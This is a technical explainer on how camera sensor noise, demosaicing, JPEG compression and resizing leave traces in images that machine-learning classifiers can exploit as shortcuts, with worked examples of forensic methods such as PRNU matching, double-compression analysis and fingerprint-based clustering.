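# Camera, Scanner and Compression Traces as Shortcuts in Machine Learning, and Forensic Ways to Detect Them

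## How an image acquires traces of its origin, and when a trace becomes a shortcut

Acquisition traces are regularities in a digital image that come from the device, its settings or later processing rather than from the subject of the image. Most are invisible. Researchers in image forensics, the field that studies where a picture came from and whether someone altered it, have spent more than two decades developing ways to measure them. Machine-learning models can pick up the same traces without anyone intending it, because a neural network trained to sort pictures into classes will use whatever separates the classes in its training images. If all the pictures of one class came from one camera, or were compressed by one website, the network can identify the class by the traces that camera or website left. Such a network scores well in testing but fails on pictures from other sources.

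### From lens to training set

When someone photographs a potato leaf with a phone, the light first passes through the lens, which slightly curves straight lines and darkens the corners. The lens also leaves thin coloured fringes along edges, because glass bends different colours by different amounts. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, consider these fringes perhaps the most useful lens trace for forensic work. The light then reaches the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. No two cells respond to light in exactly the same way, so the sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern of its own on every picture. Forensic analysts call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Each picture also contains random noise, which changes from shot to shot.

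The sensor's cells measure only brightness, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers them. Each cell records one colour, and the phone calculates the other two from neighbouring cells. This calculation, called demosaicing, leaves a repeating pattern of dependence between pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore calculated rather than measured, as Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues point out in *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021). The phone's image processor then balances the colours, applies a tone curve, reduces noise, which smooths away some fine texture, and sharpens, which leaves light and dark rims along edges. Manufacturers tune these steps to taste, and their colour settings can correlate with the continent where a phone is sold. Delbracio and colleagues report that some manufacturers sell the same camera with slightly more vivid colours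 in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

Phones now also take several frames in a burst and merge them. The frames merge less completely where something moved, so the strength of the noise varies across the picture. Some phones also pass zoomed or night-time shots through generative networks, which invent plausible detail. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a number plate on which the zoom has turned an R into an A and an M into an N. Such processing changes what the picture shows, so the trace can no longer be cleanly separated from the content.

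The phone saves the file, usually as a JPEG. This format divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off their fine detail, which leaves a faint grid and a rounding pattern that depends on the encoder's settings. Uploading the picture often adds a second round of compression at the website's own settings. Resizing computes new pixels as weighted mixtures of old ones, which leaves periodic dependencies among them. Cropping shifts the old block grid relative to the new corner and discards the margins, where lens traces are strongest. Finally, whoever assembles the training set shrinks every picture to the size the network accepts, often a few hundred pixels on a side. Each step weakens the traces left by earlier ones but does not reliably erase them.

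Images can differ in their traces without differing in what they show. To test forgery detectors, Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, took a thousand raw photographs, halved their resolution to remove the original camera's traces, and ran each one through two simulated processing pipelines. They then pasted part of one version into the other. The combined image shows a single undisturbed scene, and its two regions differ only in their traces. An experiment on shortcuts needs the same construction, because it varies the trace while keeping the content fixed.

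### Device, model and processing chain

Traces differ in how many images share them. PRNU is specific to one sensor, which makes it a device fingerprint. All cameras of a model share traces from their lens design, filter layout, demosaicing software and default JPEG settings. A website that recompresses images leaves traces on all of them, regardless of which device took them. Traces that depend on the processing are called pipeline traces. Most model-level traces are also pipeline traces, because cameras of the same model process images in largely the same way. Images that share a source at any of these levels form a provenance group.

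In practice the levels overlap. Böhme and Kirchner know of no single characteristic that differs systematically between models and stays the same within each, so identifying a model requires combining many measurements. Li and Law (2025) reviewed thirty studies in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning-Based Source Camera Identification and Device Linking* and found that deep networks identify models well but are much weaker at telling individual devices apart. Device fingerprints are also less distinctive than they once seemed. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) found that fingerprints from recent phones of the same model share a component, and that match scores vary with the software version, possibly because the processing changed. A software update may therefore be enough to move a phone into a different provenance group.

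The level determines when a shortcut will break. A shortcut that relies on a device fingerprint stops working when the owner replaces the phone, while one that relies on a website's recompression keeps working across new phones until the website changes its encoder.

All of these traces lie in the pixels. The file header separately stores metadata, including make, model, time, exposure and sometimes location. This metadata can be surprisingly distinctive: among images from 30 phones of only four models, Loison and colleagues counted 125 different combinations of resolution and header tags. Headers are easy to strip, although Böhme and Kirchner note that falsifying one consistently takes skill and patience. The header is a convenient record of origin for someone auditing a dataset, but deleting it does not prevent shortcuts. The pixels stay the same, and most image classifiers never receive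 the header because the loading software passes on only pixel values.

### One class, one camera

Suppose an agricultural institute wants a program that recognises blight on potato leaves. It collects 1,000 photographs of blighted leaves from a farm in a wet valley, where the farmer uses camera A, and 1,000 of healthy leaves from a dry hillside farm, where the farmer uses camera B. It trains a network on 1,600 of the photographs, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 400. The rule "camera A means blight" would classify all 400 correctly. A rule based on the brown patches on the leaves may do equally well, so the institute can't tell from the test score which rule the network learned.

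*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real use. In its toy example, a small, fully connected network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network relied on position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and even a count of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have solved the original task, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended cue.

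The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. A spurious correlation is an association in the data between an irrelevant feature and the label. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. A confounder, in the causal sense, is a common cause of the feature and the label. In the potato example, the farm is the confounder, because its damp valley brings on blight and the farm also determines which camera takes the picture. The camera is the misleading cue. If a single farm instead sent every suspicious leaf to a laboratory that owned camera A, the disease would determine the camera, and the same shortcut would be available without a confounder. Much of the machine-learning literature calls the misleading cue a "confounder", which the survey advises against.

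The institute's problem came from how it gathered pictures, and the survey calls such correlations sampling-induced. Other correlations already exist in the world. Owls are mostly out at night, and photographs taken at night need more amplification, which adds noise. Noise would therefore predict "owl" even in a perfectly random sample of bird photographs. Better collection removes sampling-induced correlations but not ones like this.

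Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. An analyst trying to identify cameras needs the trace, and the leaf in the photograph is irrelevant. The review *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) describes a network that was meant to date photographs by the ageing of the sensor but succeeded because of the tilt of the camera.

### Five conditions for harm

A trace causes errors when it is present in the images, it correlates with the label, the model can detect it, the model relies on it, and that correlation changes between training and deployment. Each condition can hold without the next.

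In a well-mixed collection, images normally carry traces of their cameras, but the traces are not associated with the label. If camera A took 500 of the blighted leaves and 500 of the healthy ones, and camera B took the rest, every picture would still carry its trace, but the probability of blight would be 0.5 for either camera. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, gives a definition that also applies to images: an attribute a is spuriously correlated with a label y when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). In the institute's original collection, the probability of blight given camera A is 1, against 0.5 overall. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), a dataset audit, uses the word utility for how much information an attribute gives about the label.

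Now suppose that cameras A and B are two phones of the same model with the same software and settings. Phone and disease are perfectly linked in the institute's records, but little beyond PRNU separates the phones' pictures, and scaling upsets the pixel alignment on which PRNU matching depends. A network that receives small, resized copies may be unable to tell the phones apart. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* uses the term detectability for how well someone could infer an attribute from the image alone. Attributes high in both utility and detectability carry the greatest risk. However, the brown patches also score high on both, and the network should use them, so someone who knows potatoes has to review the attributes that the two measures flag.

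A model can also have access to a trace and not use it. Which cue a network adopts depends on more than how well each cue predicts the label. When several cues were equally valid, the networks in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tended to use the simpler ones, such as colour before orientation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks can prefer a more available feature to a more predictive one. A network could therefore rely on a camera trace that matches the label nine times in ten instead of leaf damage that matches it almost always. It can equally prefer the leaf damage to the trace. In *SpurBreast* (2025), a collection of breast scans with attributes deliberately linked to the labels, some of these attributes reduced accuracy slightly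 and others greatly. A small reduction could mean that the cue was hard to recover or that the model did not use it, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which.

Reliance does no visible damage as long as the link holds. If the institute only ever runs its program on these two farms with these two cameras, the answers stay correct for the wrong reason. A random test split reproduces this situation, so good results on it are reassuring but don't show whether the program relies on the camera trace. If the valley farmer later replaces camera A with a camera B, the link no longer holds.

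When all five conditions hold, a network that reads only the camera scores 100% on the original arrangement, 50% when each camera photographs both classes equally, and 0% when the farms exchange cameras. If the original link held for only 90% of the pictures, the scores would be 90%, 50% and 10%. The exchange is the most revealing test. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in language, formalises it by training a robot on task A with visual cue A and task B with cue B, then testing it on A with cue B and B with cue A. The paper separately counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue, which distinguishes a robot following the shortcut from one that is merely confused.

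### Why this is not ordinary robustness

A shortcut arises when the way images were processed correlates with their labels across the collection. This can happen even when the brown patches are perfectly clear and the compression is too mild for anyone to notice. Robustness research studies a different problem, in which blur, noise or heavy compression damages an image so that the patches disappear and the network misses them.

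*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether a change in image processing affects a model's accuracy and whether the model uses processing as a shortcut. It studies encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, for use in other tasks. The experimenters labelled each test picture according to the training pictures with the most similar representations, and varied only the processing. In the first arrangement, which is the usual robustness test, all training pictures shared a processing setting that differed from the test picture's. In the second, all training pictures had the test picture's setting except those of the correct class. In the third, only those of the correct class had it, so processing pointed towards the right answer. For some encoders, tying processing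 to class changed accuracy far more than the plain mismatch did. A model can therefore pass a standard robustness benchmark and still be vulnerable to a shortcut based on the same compression.

### Probes, chance and AUROC

A linear probe is the usual tool for testing whether a representation contains a trace. The experimenter freezes the encoder and trains only a simple classifier on its output. For a representation z, the probe calculates a score w·z + b for each camera, with separate weights w and offset b, and picks the camera with the highest score. The probe is too simple to do much image analysis, so if it succeeds, the information was already in the representation in an easily readable form. This does not show that a model built on the encoder relies on the trace, since the model may give that information no weight. A failed probe does not rule out a trace either, because a more flexible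 classifier might still find it.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would be right. Ramos and colleagues asked probes to identify one of four resizing methods, where chance is 25%, and one of nine camera manufacturers, where it is 11.11%. Those figures assume classes of equal size. If 80% of the pictures come from one phone, a probe that always names that phone is right 80% of the time without detecting any camera traces. A probe can also rely on subject matter, for example if bird photographers favour long lenses. For the acquisition probes, the researchers therefore balanced the classes, kept each photographer's pictures entirely in either the training set or the test set, and masked the central 95% of every image.

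When a detector scores how likely it is that camera A took a picture, its accuracy depends on the threshold above which a picture is attributed to A. Lowering the threshold catches more of camera A's pictures (the true-positive rate) but also lets in more of camera B's (the false-positive rate). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random picture from camera A scores higher than a random picture from camera B, with ties counting half, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if three pictures from A score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three from B score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the picture from A scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.78.

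AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can overstate how well a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. Loison and colleagues found that, on iPhones running iOS 26.1, a standard PRNU score had an AUROC of 0.753 but detected only 11.2% of true matches at a false-positive rate of 5%.

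## Sensor noise as the fingerprint of a single device

The PRNU scores that Loison and colleagues computed for recent iPhones are based on a method that Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan published in 2006. It compares the noise in a questioned photograph with a camera's noise pattern, which the analyst extracts from other pictures taken by that camera.

### A fixed pattern in the sensor

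Sensor cells differ in sensitivity because silicon is never quite uniform and manufacturing leaves small imperfections. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, a review of the field, gives the usual model of a picture:

I = I₀ + I₀·K + θ

Here I₀ is the noise-free picture, K is the PRNU pattern, with one value for each pixel, and θ is all the other noise. A cell with K = 0.005 gives readings half a per cent too high. The error is one grey level where the brightness is 200, a quarter of a level where it is 50, and zero in complete darkness. The pattern also vanishes where the light is so strong that every cell reaches its maximum.

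K looks random and has one value for each sensor pixel, so two sensors are extremely unlikely to share it by chance, although *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020) challenges the assumption that no two devices match. According to Kirchner, K is also stable over time and survives compression and filtering well. Each sensor in a device has its own pattern. An iPhone 15 Pro has four sensors (Klier and Baier, *Source Camera Identification*, 2025), so one owner's photographs can carry four different patterns.

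### Estimating the pattern

The analyst starts with a set of reference images known to come from the camera. A denoising filter F produces a smooth copy of each image, and subtracting the copy from the original gives the noise residual, W = I − F(I). The subtraction removes most of the scene, which is far stronger than the PRNU. The filter also smooths away some fine texture as if it were noise, so traces of foliage or fabric remain in the residual. The residual also contains random noise, which in a single image is usually much stronger than the fixed pattern.

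The 2006 method averages the residuals. Random noise and leftover texture differ between pictures, so they gradually cancel, while K remains because it is the same in all of them.

The later maximum-likelihood version takes account of brightness. It treats each residual as W = K·I + η, where η is random noise of constant strength. Dividing W by I gives an estimate of K from one picture, but the division also scales the noise, so a dark pixel gives a much worse estimate than a bright one. The best combination weights each picture's estimate by I², which leads to the formula

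K̂ = Σ W·I / Σ I²

where the sums run over the reference images, separately for each pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200 and residual +2 in one picture, and brightness 50 and residual −1 in another. The two separate estimates are 0.01 and −0.02, and their plain average is −0.005. The formula gives (400 − 50) / (40,000 + 2,500), or about 0.008, because the bright picture counts sixteen times as much as the dark one.

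Evenly lit, featureless pictures are best for estimating a camera's fingerprint, and Kirchner says a handful is usually enough. An analyst needs many more pictures if they show ordinary scenes. The raw estimate also contains patterns that many cameras share, such as those from the repeating layout of the colour filters and the JPEG block grid. Kirchner strongly recommends removing them by subtracting averages and filtering out regular frequencies. An analyst who skips this step can mistake traces of shared processing for the fingerprint of a single device, and so wrongly match two cameras.

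### Measuring a match

To test a questioned image, the analyst computes its residual W and compares it with K̂·I, the pattern that the camera should have left at that image's brightness. The usual measure is normalised correlation. For two patterns X and Y with means X̄ and Ȳ, it is

ρ = Σ (X − X̄)(Y − Ȳ) / √[ Σ (X − X̄)² · Σ (Y − Ȳ)² ]

with the sums taken over all pixels. Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Even true matches score low, because most of the residual is random noise, but the number of pixels makes up for this.

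Take a sensor whose sensitivity varies by half a per cent (one standard deviation) and a picture of uniform brightness 128. The PRNU signal then has a standard deviation s of 0.64 grey levels. Let the other noise in the residual have a standard deviation σ of 3 grey levels, so that its variance is some 22 times that of the signal. Averaging n reference images of the same brightness leaves the signal alone and divides the noise variance by n. The expected correlation for a true match is therefore

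ρ = s² / √[ (s² + σ²)(s² + σ²/n) ]

With 50 reference images, the correlation is 0.41 / √(9.41 × 0.59), or about 0.17. If the patterns are unrelated, the correlation over N pixels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, which is 0.004 for a patch of 256 × 256 pixels (N = 65,536). The match is therefore about 45 standard deviations above chance, even though the pattern is invisible in the picture. Using only five reference images would lower the correlation to 0.09, and no number of them could raise it above 0.21, because the noise in the questioned image remains. A larger patch helps more than extra reference images do, because doubling its sides halves the chance variation while the correlation stays at 0.17.

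A correlation threshold that suits one sensor may not suit another, so analysts often use peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) instead. They slide one pattern over the other, compute the correlation at every shift, and find the peak. PCE is the square of the peak correlation divided by the average squared correlation at all shifts outside a small area around the peak, usually 11 × 11 positions. It measures the peak relative to the background correlation in the same comparison. In the example, PCE is about 45², or roughly 2,000.

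The customary threshold of 60 comes from *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which used over a million Flickr pictures taken by 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At this threshold, the test attributed 97.62% of pictures to the correct camera and raised a false alarm in about 2.4 of every 100,000 comparisons with the wrong camera. These figures apply to uncropped images.

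That false-alarm rate is low but far higher than random noise alone would produce. A PCE of 60 corresponds to a correlation almost eight standard deviations from zero, which independent noise would reach less than once in a trillion comparisons. Most of the false alarms must have another cause, such as processing artefacts that different cameras share or wrong records of which camera took a picture. The 45 standard deviations in the example also assume an ideal sensor, so they can't be turned into a probability of error for a real photograph. Klier and Baier assessed 100 publications on identifying source cameras and consider the datasets behind the method's published error rates obsolete.

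*PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) is a harder test because it uses newer cameras and fewer reference images. It contains photographs of the same office taken with 126 sensors released between 2016 and 2024. The reference images were taken from one side of the room and the test images from the other, so that a method could not succeed by recognising the scene. Each method had to pick the right sensor out of 76, using five reference images per sensor and reduced copies of the pictures. The classic method was right 29% of the time, against about 1% for guessing. Replacing its filter with the neural denoiser Restormer raised this to 59%, and adding a network trained to compare residuals with fingerprints raised it to 74%. The classic filter evidently missed much of the usable signal, so a failed match with it is weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

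### Grouping images without a reference camera

Someone who inherits a training set rarely has the cameras that produced it, so they usually have to group the images by sensor using only the images themselves. Klier and Baier call this exploration, as opposed to verification (checking one known camera) and identification (choosing among several).

The basic idea is to treat each residual as a crude fingerprint and group similar ones. *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013) does this with a simple algorithm that starts with each image as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the closest pair and replaces the two with their average. As a cluster grows, its random noise cancels and its average becomes a better estimate of K. The averages of large enough clusters can then serve as reference fingerprints for cameras the analyst has never seen.

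Early merges are risky because they compare single residuals, and a wrong merge spoils every later merge that builds on it. Two single residuals from the sensor in the worked example would have an expected correlation of only 0.044. That is still 11 standard deviations above chance, so grouping would be easy if real residuals contained only PRNU and independent noise. But they contain much more, and *Accurate and Scalable Image Clustering Based On Sparse Representation of Camera Fingerprint* (Phan, Boato and De Natale, 2018) reports that correlations within cameras and between cameras overlap heavily. The number of comparisons adds to the problem. A collection of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs, and some 1,200 of them would match wrongly even at the false-alarm rate of the Flickr test, which compared images with full fingerprints.

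Phan and colleagues therefore look at many images at once. Their method tries to reconstruct each residual as a weighted sum of the others, with no negative weights and a penalty on the total weight. The penalty drives most weights to zero, and the images that keep a positive weight are probably from the same camera. If the columns of a matrix X hold the residuals and those of Z hold the weights, the method minimises

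½‖XZ − X‖² + γ‖Z‖₁

where γ sets the strength of the penalty, and a further condition prevents any image from reconstructing itself. An ordinary clustering algorithm then divides the images according to these weights. On two standard forensic collections, Dresden and VISION, the method grouped images more accurately than earlier ones and tolerated a second round of JPEG compression.

For large collections, comparing everything with everything takes too long. Lin and Li (2017), in *Large-Scale Image Clustering Based on Camera Fingerprints*, get round this in stages:

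1. They discard dark and saturated images, turn upright ones on their side, and take a residual from the centre of each green channel. A random projection compresses the residuals while roughly preserving the distances between them.
2. They use the compressed versions to find images that might belong together and divide the collection into coarse clusters.
3. Within each coarse cluster they compare the full residuals, split the cluster into small, reliable groups, average each group, and merge groups whose averages match.
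4. The averages then attract images that are still unassigned. Very small clusters go back into the pool for another round.

The threshold for merging depends on the size and quality of the groups. In the worked example, averages of ten images from the same sensor would correlate at about 0.31 and averages of fifty at about 0.69, compared with 0.044 for single images. Averaging also strengthens any artefact that two cameras share, so a threshold low enough to merge single images could also merge large groups from different cameras.

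Lin and Li designed the method for collections with many cameras and few pictures from each, as on photo-sharing sites. A training set like the potato growers', with two cameras and 1,000 pictures from each, is much easier to group, but a device shortcut can also do the most damage there. Klier and Baier recommend judging a grouping by its homogeneity, which is high when each cluster contains pictures from only one camera, and its completeness, which is high when all of a camera's pictures are in the same cluster. When looking for shortcuts, splitting one camera into three clusters is usually a smaller mistake than merging two cameras that photographed different classes, because merging them hides the link between camera and class.

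### Fingerprint readers and medical scanners

The method needs only a sensor with a fixed pattern, so it is not limited to conventional photographs. In *Identifying Sensors from Fingerprint Images*, Bartlow, Kalka and colleagues (2009) applied it to 20 fingerprint readers, using three databases. They computed a reference pattern for each reader, correlated it with the residuals of test scans, and concluded that it is feasible to tell individual readers apart. Twenty devices are too few to establish a false-alarm rate like that of the Flickr test. A scratch on a reader's glass, which is not PRNU, could also contribute to a match, and a network could exploit it just as well as PRNU.

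Iris and finger-vein scanners generally use camera chips under near-infrared light, so the model should apply to them with little change. Medical scanners differ more. A digital X-ray comes from a flat grid of detector cells with unequal sensitivity, much like a camera's, but the equipment normally measures these differences in a calibration exposure and corrects for them. Only the errors of the correction remain, and they can change at the next calibration. In a CT scanner, the detector cells do not correspond to pixels in the finished image. The scanner calculates each slice from readings taken at many angles as the detectors rotate around the patient, so a badly calibrated cell tends to leave a faint ring instead of one wrong pixel. An analyst can look for patterns that recur in a scanner's slices, but the formula for K̂ does not apply directly.

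### Why position matters

Both the estimate and the correlation assume that a given pixel comes from the same sensor cell in every image. If the picture in the worked example is shifted by one pixel, each residual value is compared with the K of a neighbouring cell, and the expected correlation drops from 0.17 to about zero, even though the full pattern is still in the image.

Searching over all shifts makes it possible to match a cropped image but increases false alarms, since the highest of 65,536 chance correlations typically lies a little over four standard deviations above zero. Kirchner also advises repeating a failed test with one pattern turned by 180 degrees, in case the photographer held the camera upside down. If the image was resized, the search must cover scales as well, and every additional possibility requires a higher threshold. Some cameras also use software to straighten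 the curved lines that a zoom lens produces. This warps the picture by an amount that depends on the focal length, so a photograph taken at one zoom setting may fail to match a fingerprint from another.

When a network trains on randomly cropped and resized pictures, the contribution of each sensor cell lands in a different place every time. A forensic analyst can search for the right alignment, but the training includes no such search, which may be one reason why networks mostly pick up other traces.

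## Traces of camera models, compression and resizing

Unlike PRNU, the patterns that image software leaves repeat every few pixels and appear in pictures from every phone that runs the same software. Most come from JPEG compression and from interpolation, which calculates missing pixel values from neighbouring ones.

### Interpolation in the camera and in resizing software

In the usual filter mosaic, half of the sensor's cells measure green, in a checkerboard arrangement. A simple camera would fill each gap with the average of the four green values around it, so neighbours of 100, 104, 98 and 102 give 101. If an analyst later subtracts the average of the four neighbours from each green value, the result is zero (give or take rounding) at the calculated pixels and usually nonzero at the measured ones. These differences form a checkerboard over the whole picture, regardless of what it shows.

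Real cameras use more elaborate formulas, which manufacturers keep secret, so the analyst has to estimate the weights from the picture. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, solved the same problem for resized images. Their method starts with guessed weights and calculates the probability that each pixel is a weighted sum of its neighbours. It then re-estimates the weights, counting the well-predicted pixels more heavily, and repeats both steps until the weights settle. The resulting probabilities form a map of the image. A Fourier transform breaks this map into waves of different frequencies, so any regular pattern in it shows up as a few sharp peaks. Bayram, Sencar and Memon adapted this method to demosaicing to identify cameras by their interpolation algorithms.

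Resizing leaves the same kind of trace because it also calculates new pixels from old ones. Doubling the row 10, 20, 60 by linear interpolation gives 10, 15, 20, 40, 60, where every second value is the average of its two neighbours. Other scaling factors produce longer patterns. Laser Focus World's *Algorithm detects non-watermarked digital forgeries* explains that the position of the Fourier peaks reveals the factor, though with some ambiguity. For example, sampling the original every 3/4 of a pixel enlarges the picture and sampling it every 5/4 pixels shrinks it, but both produce a pattern that repeats every four pixels.

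A missing peak is poor evidence that an image was not resized, because some resizing leaves no periodic pattern. When software halves an image exactly, for example, it calculates every new pixel in the same way. Popescu and Farid demonstrated their method on uncompressed images and on JPEG and GIF files with minimal compression. Heavier compression interferes with detection by blurring the exact relations between pixels and adding a periodic pattern of its own.

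Cameras of the same model also share lens traces, which grow stronger away from the centre of the picture instead of repeating across it. To measure coloured fringes, an analyst finds the centre and magnification that best align the red channel with the green. If the red image is 0.05% larger, a red edge lies one pixel too far out at 2,000 pixels from the centre, but only a tenth of a pixel too far out at 200. A small crop from the middle of the picture therefore contains almost none of this trace. On a zoom lens, the magnification also changes with the focal length.

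### What JPEG does to a block

A JPEG encoder first converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Most encoders, but not all, then halve the resolution of the colour channels horizontally and vertically, so four pixels share one pair of colour values. This step, called chroma subsampling, is hard to see but easy to measure, because it removes the finest detail from the colour channels.

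The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. Ozaman (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification*, gives the formula for a block with pixel values b(x, y):

C(u, v) = α(u) α(v) Σₓ Σᵧ b(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

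Here x, y, u and v run from 0 to 7, α(0) = 1/√8, and α is 1/2 for indices 1 to 7. The coefficient C(0, 0) is eight times the block's average value. The other coefficients measure how strongly the block varies, from broad gradients at low u and v to pixel-by-pixel alternation at u = v = 7.

Up to this point, the decoder can reconstruct the block exactly. Quantisation then loses information, because the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 3.7, so the encoder stores 4 and the decoder multiplies it by 10 to get 40. The same step applies to that coefficient in every block, so its decoded values across the image are all multiples of 10. A 12-megapixel photograph has 187,500 blocks in its brightness channel, enough for a histogram of these values to show a clear comb shape.

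The 64 step sizes form a quantisation table, and the colour channels usually have a separate table with coarser steps. Manufacturers and software companies choose their own tables. In *Digital Image Ballistics from JPEG Quantization*, Farid (2006) proposed comparing an image's table with databases of tables from cameras and photo-editing programs. A match with a camera supports the claimed source, and a match with an editing program suggests that someone re-saved the picture after it was taken.

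### A second compression

When a website recompresses an uploaded photograph, it starts from coefficients that already lie on a comb. Suppose the phone used a step of 10 and the website uses a step of 7, with the two block grids aligned:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after step 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Divided by 7 | 0 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 5.71 | 7.14 | 8.57 | 10 |
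| Value after step 7 | 0 | 7 | 21 | 28 | 42 | 49 | 63 | 70 |

The first compression changed the original 37 to 40, and the second changed it to 42. A single compression with step 7 would have changed it to 35, and would have left coefficients at every multiple of 7. After both compressions, the values 14, 35 and 56 are missing, and the same gaps recur every 70 units. In a real picture, a few coefficients still land on 14 and 56, because the decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers between the two compressions, which shifts the coefficients slightly. For example, a coefficient of 10 that shifts past 10.5 becomes 14.

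Peaks appear when the second quantization step is larger than the first. With a step of 7 followed by a step of 10, the value 10 collects all values that were at 7 or 14, while 20 collects only those that were at 21. Recompression with the same step leaves hardly any trace, because values that are already multiples of the step stay the same. Cropping between the two compressions also hides the gaps if it shifts the block grid, because each new block then mixes pieces of several old ones. The analyst can test all 64 possible grid positions for the old comb pattern, which works as long as the second compression was mild.

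The gaps and peaks depend on both steps, so training photographs from two phones can have different histograms even after passing through the same website. The photographs share the website's final table, but the phones used different tables first.

### What is in the header and what is in the pixels

A JPEG file contains the quantisation tables needed to decode it. It also contains the chroma subsampling settings and the Huffman codes, which the encoder uses to store the numbers compactly. Anyone can read these entries without examining the pixels, and together they are quite distinctive. *Digital Image Authentication from JPEG Headers* (Kee, Johnson and Farid, 2011) combined them with properties of the embedded thumbnail and the metadata into a signature, and compared 1.3 million images from 773 cameras and phones. The signature matched only one camera for 62% of the images, and at most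 three for 80%. These figures apply to files as the cameras saved them, and a website that recompresses its uploads replaces most of the signature with its own.

Converting a JPEG to PNG removes the quantisation tables, the Huffman codes and usually the thumbnail. PNG compression is lossless, so the pixels stay as the JPEG decoder produced them, and the block grid, comb-shaped histograms and blurred colour channels survive. An analyst can reconstruct much of the lost quantisation table by cutting the picture into blocks, applying the DCT again and finding the largest step for each coefficient whose multiples fit its histogram. This fails only for coefficients that the encoder rounded to zero in every block, usually those for the finest detail. The Huffman codes leave no trace in the pixels because they affect only the file size. A compression shortcut therefore survives the conversion. This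 also matters for detectors of AI-generated images when the real photographs started out as JPEGs and the generated pictures did not.

In Ozaman, a classifier correctly identified which of four phones had taken 19 of 21 test images, using only the mean and variance of 49 DCT coefficients calculated from the decoded pictures. But the two Android phones had saved JPEGs and the two iPhones had saved HEIC files, and both errors confused one iPhone with the other. The classifier may therefore have relied partly on differences between the file formats, as Ozaman acknowledges, and 21 images are too few to estimate its accuracy reliably.

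### Networks that recognise camera models

All these measurements require someone to know in advance what to look for. Bondi, Baroffio and colleagues (2016), in *First Steps Toward Camera Model Identification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead let a network find the traces. They cut photographs from 18 camera models into patches of 64 × 64 pixels and trained a small network with four convolutional layers to identify the camera model. Linear classifiers then made the final decision from the 128 numbers the network calculated for each patch. The system was right 93% of the time from a single patch.

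Bondi and colleagues tested the network on scenes it had not seen and on different devices of the same models, so it could not have relied on familiar buildings or individual sensors and must have learned something that cameras of one model share. Two Sony models were the main source of errors, with accuracies of 63.5% and 56.0%. They had the fewest pictures in the collection, and they may also process images similarly. A preliminary attempt to identify individual devices with the same technique failed. The learned features transferred to ten camera models not used in training. With new linear classifiers fitted to ten photographs per model, and a vote over 32 patches from each test image, accuracy was again 93%.

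That network is now outdated. Hadwiger and Riess (2020), in *The Forchheim Image Database for Camera Identification in the Wild*, retrained it on images from 25 phone models, each of which had photographed the same 143 scenes. It identified the right model for only 71.4% of patches, where guessing would give 4%. EfficientNet-B5, a general-purpose image classifier, reached 96.3%. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by subject, and it did better on patches than the networks that forensic researchers had designed for the task. Ordinary image classifiers can evidently learn camera traces well when they are trained on labels that depend on those traces.

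More recent results leave little room for improvement on unprocessed photographs. *Camera Model Identification with SPAIR-Swin and Entropy based Non-Homogeneous Patches* (2025) combines a transformer network with a rule that picks the most textured patches, and reports these accuracies:

| Collection | Camera models | Per 256 × 256 patch | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 18 | 99.45% | 99.87% |
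| VISION | 30 | 98.39% | 99.32% |
| Forchheim | 25 | 99.45% | 100% |
| SOCRatES | 65 | 97.46% | 98.61% |

The experiment split each dataset by image, apparently without keeping scenes separate between the training and test sets, so some of the success on VISION and SOCRatES may come from recognising what a particular owner photographed. The Forchheim figure is the least likely of the four to be inflated this way, because the scenes in that dataset are almost no help in identifying the phone.

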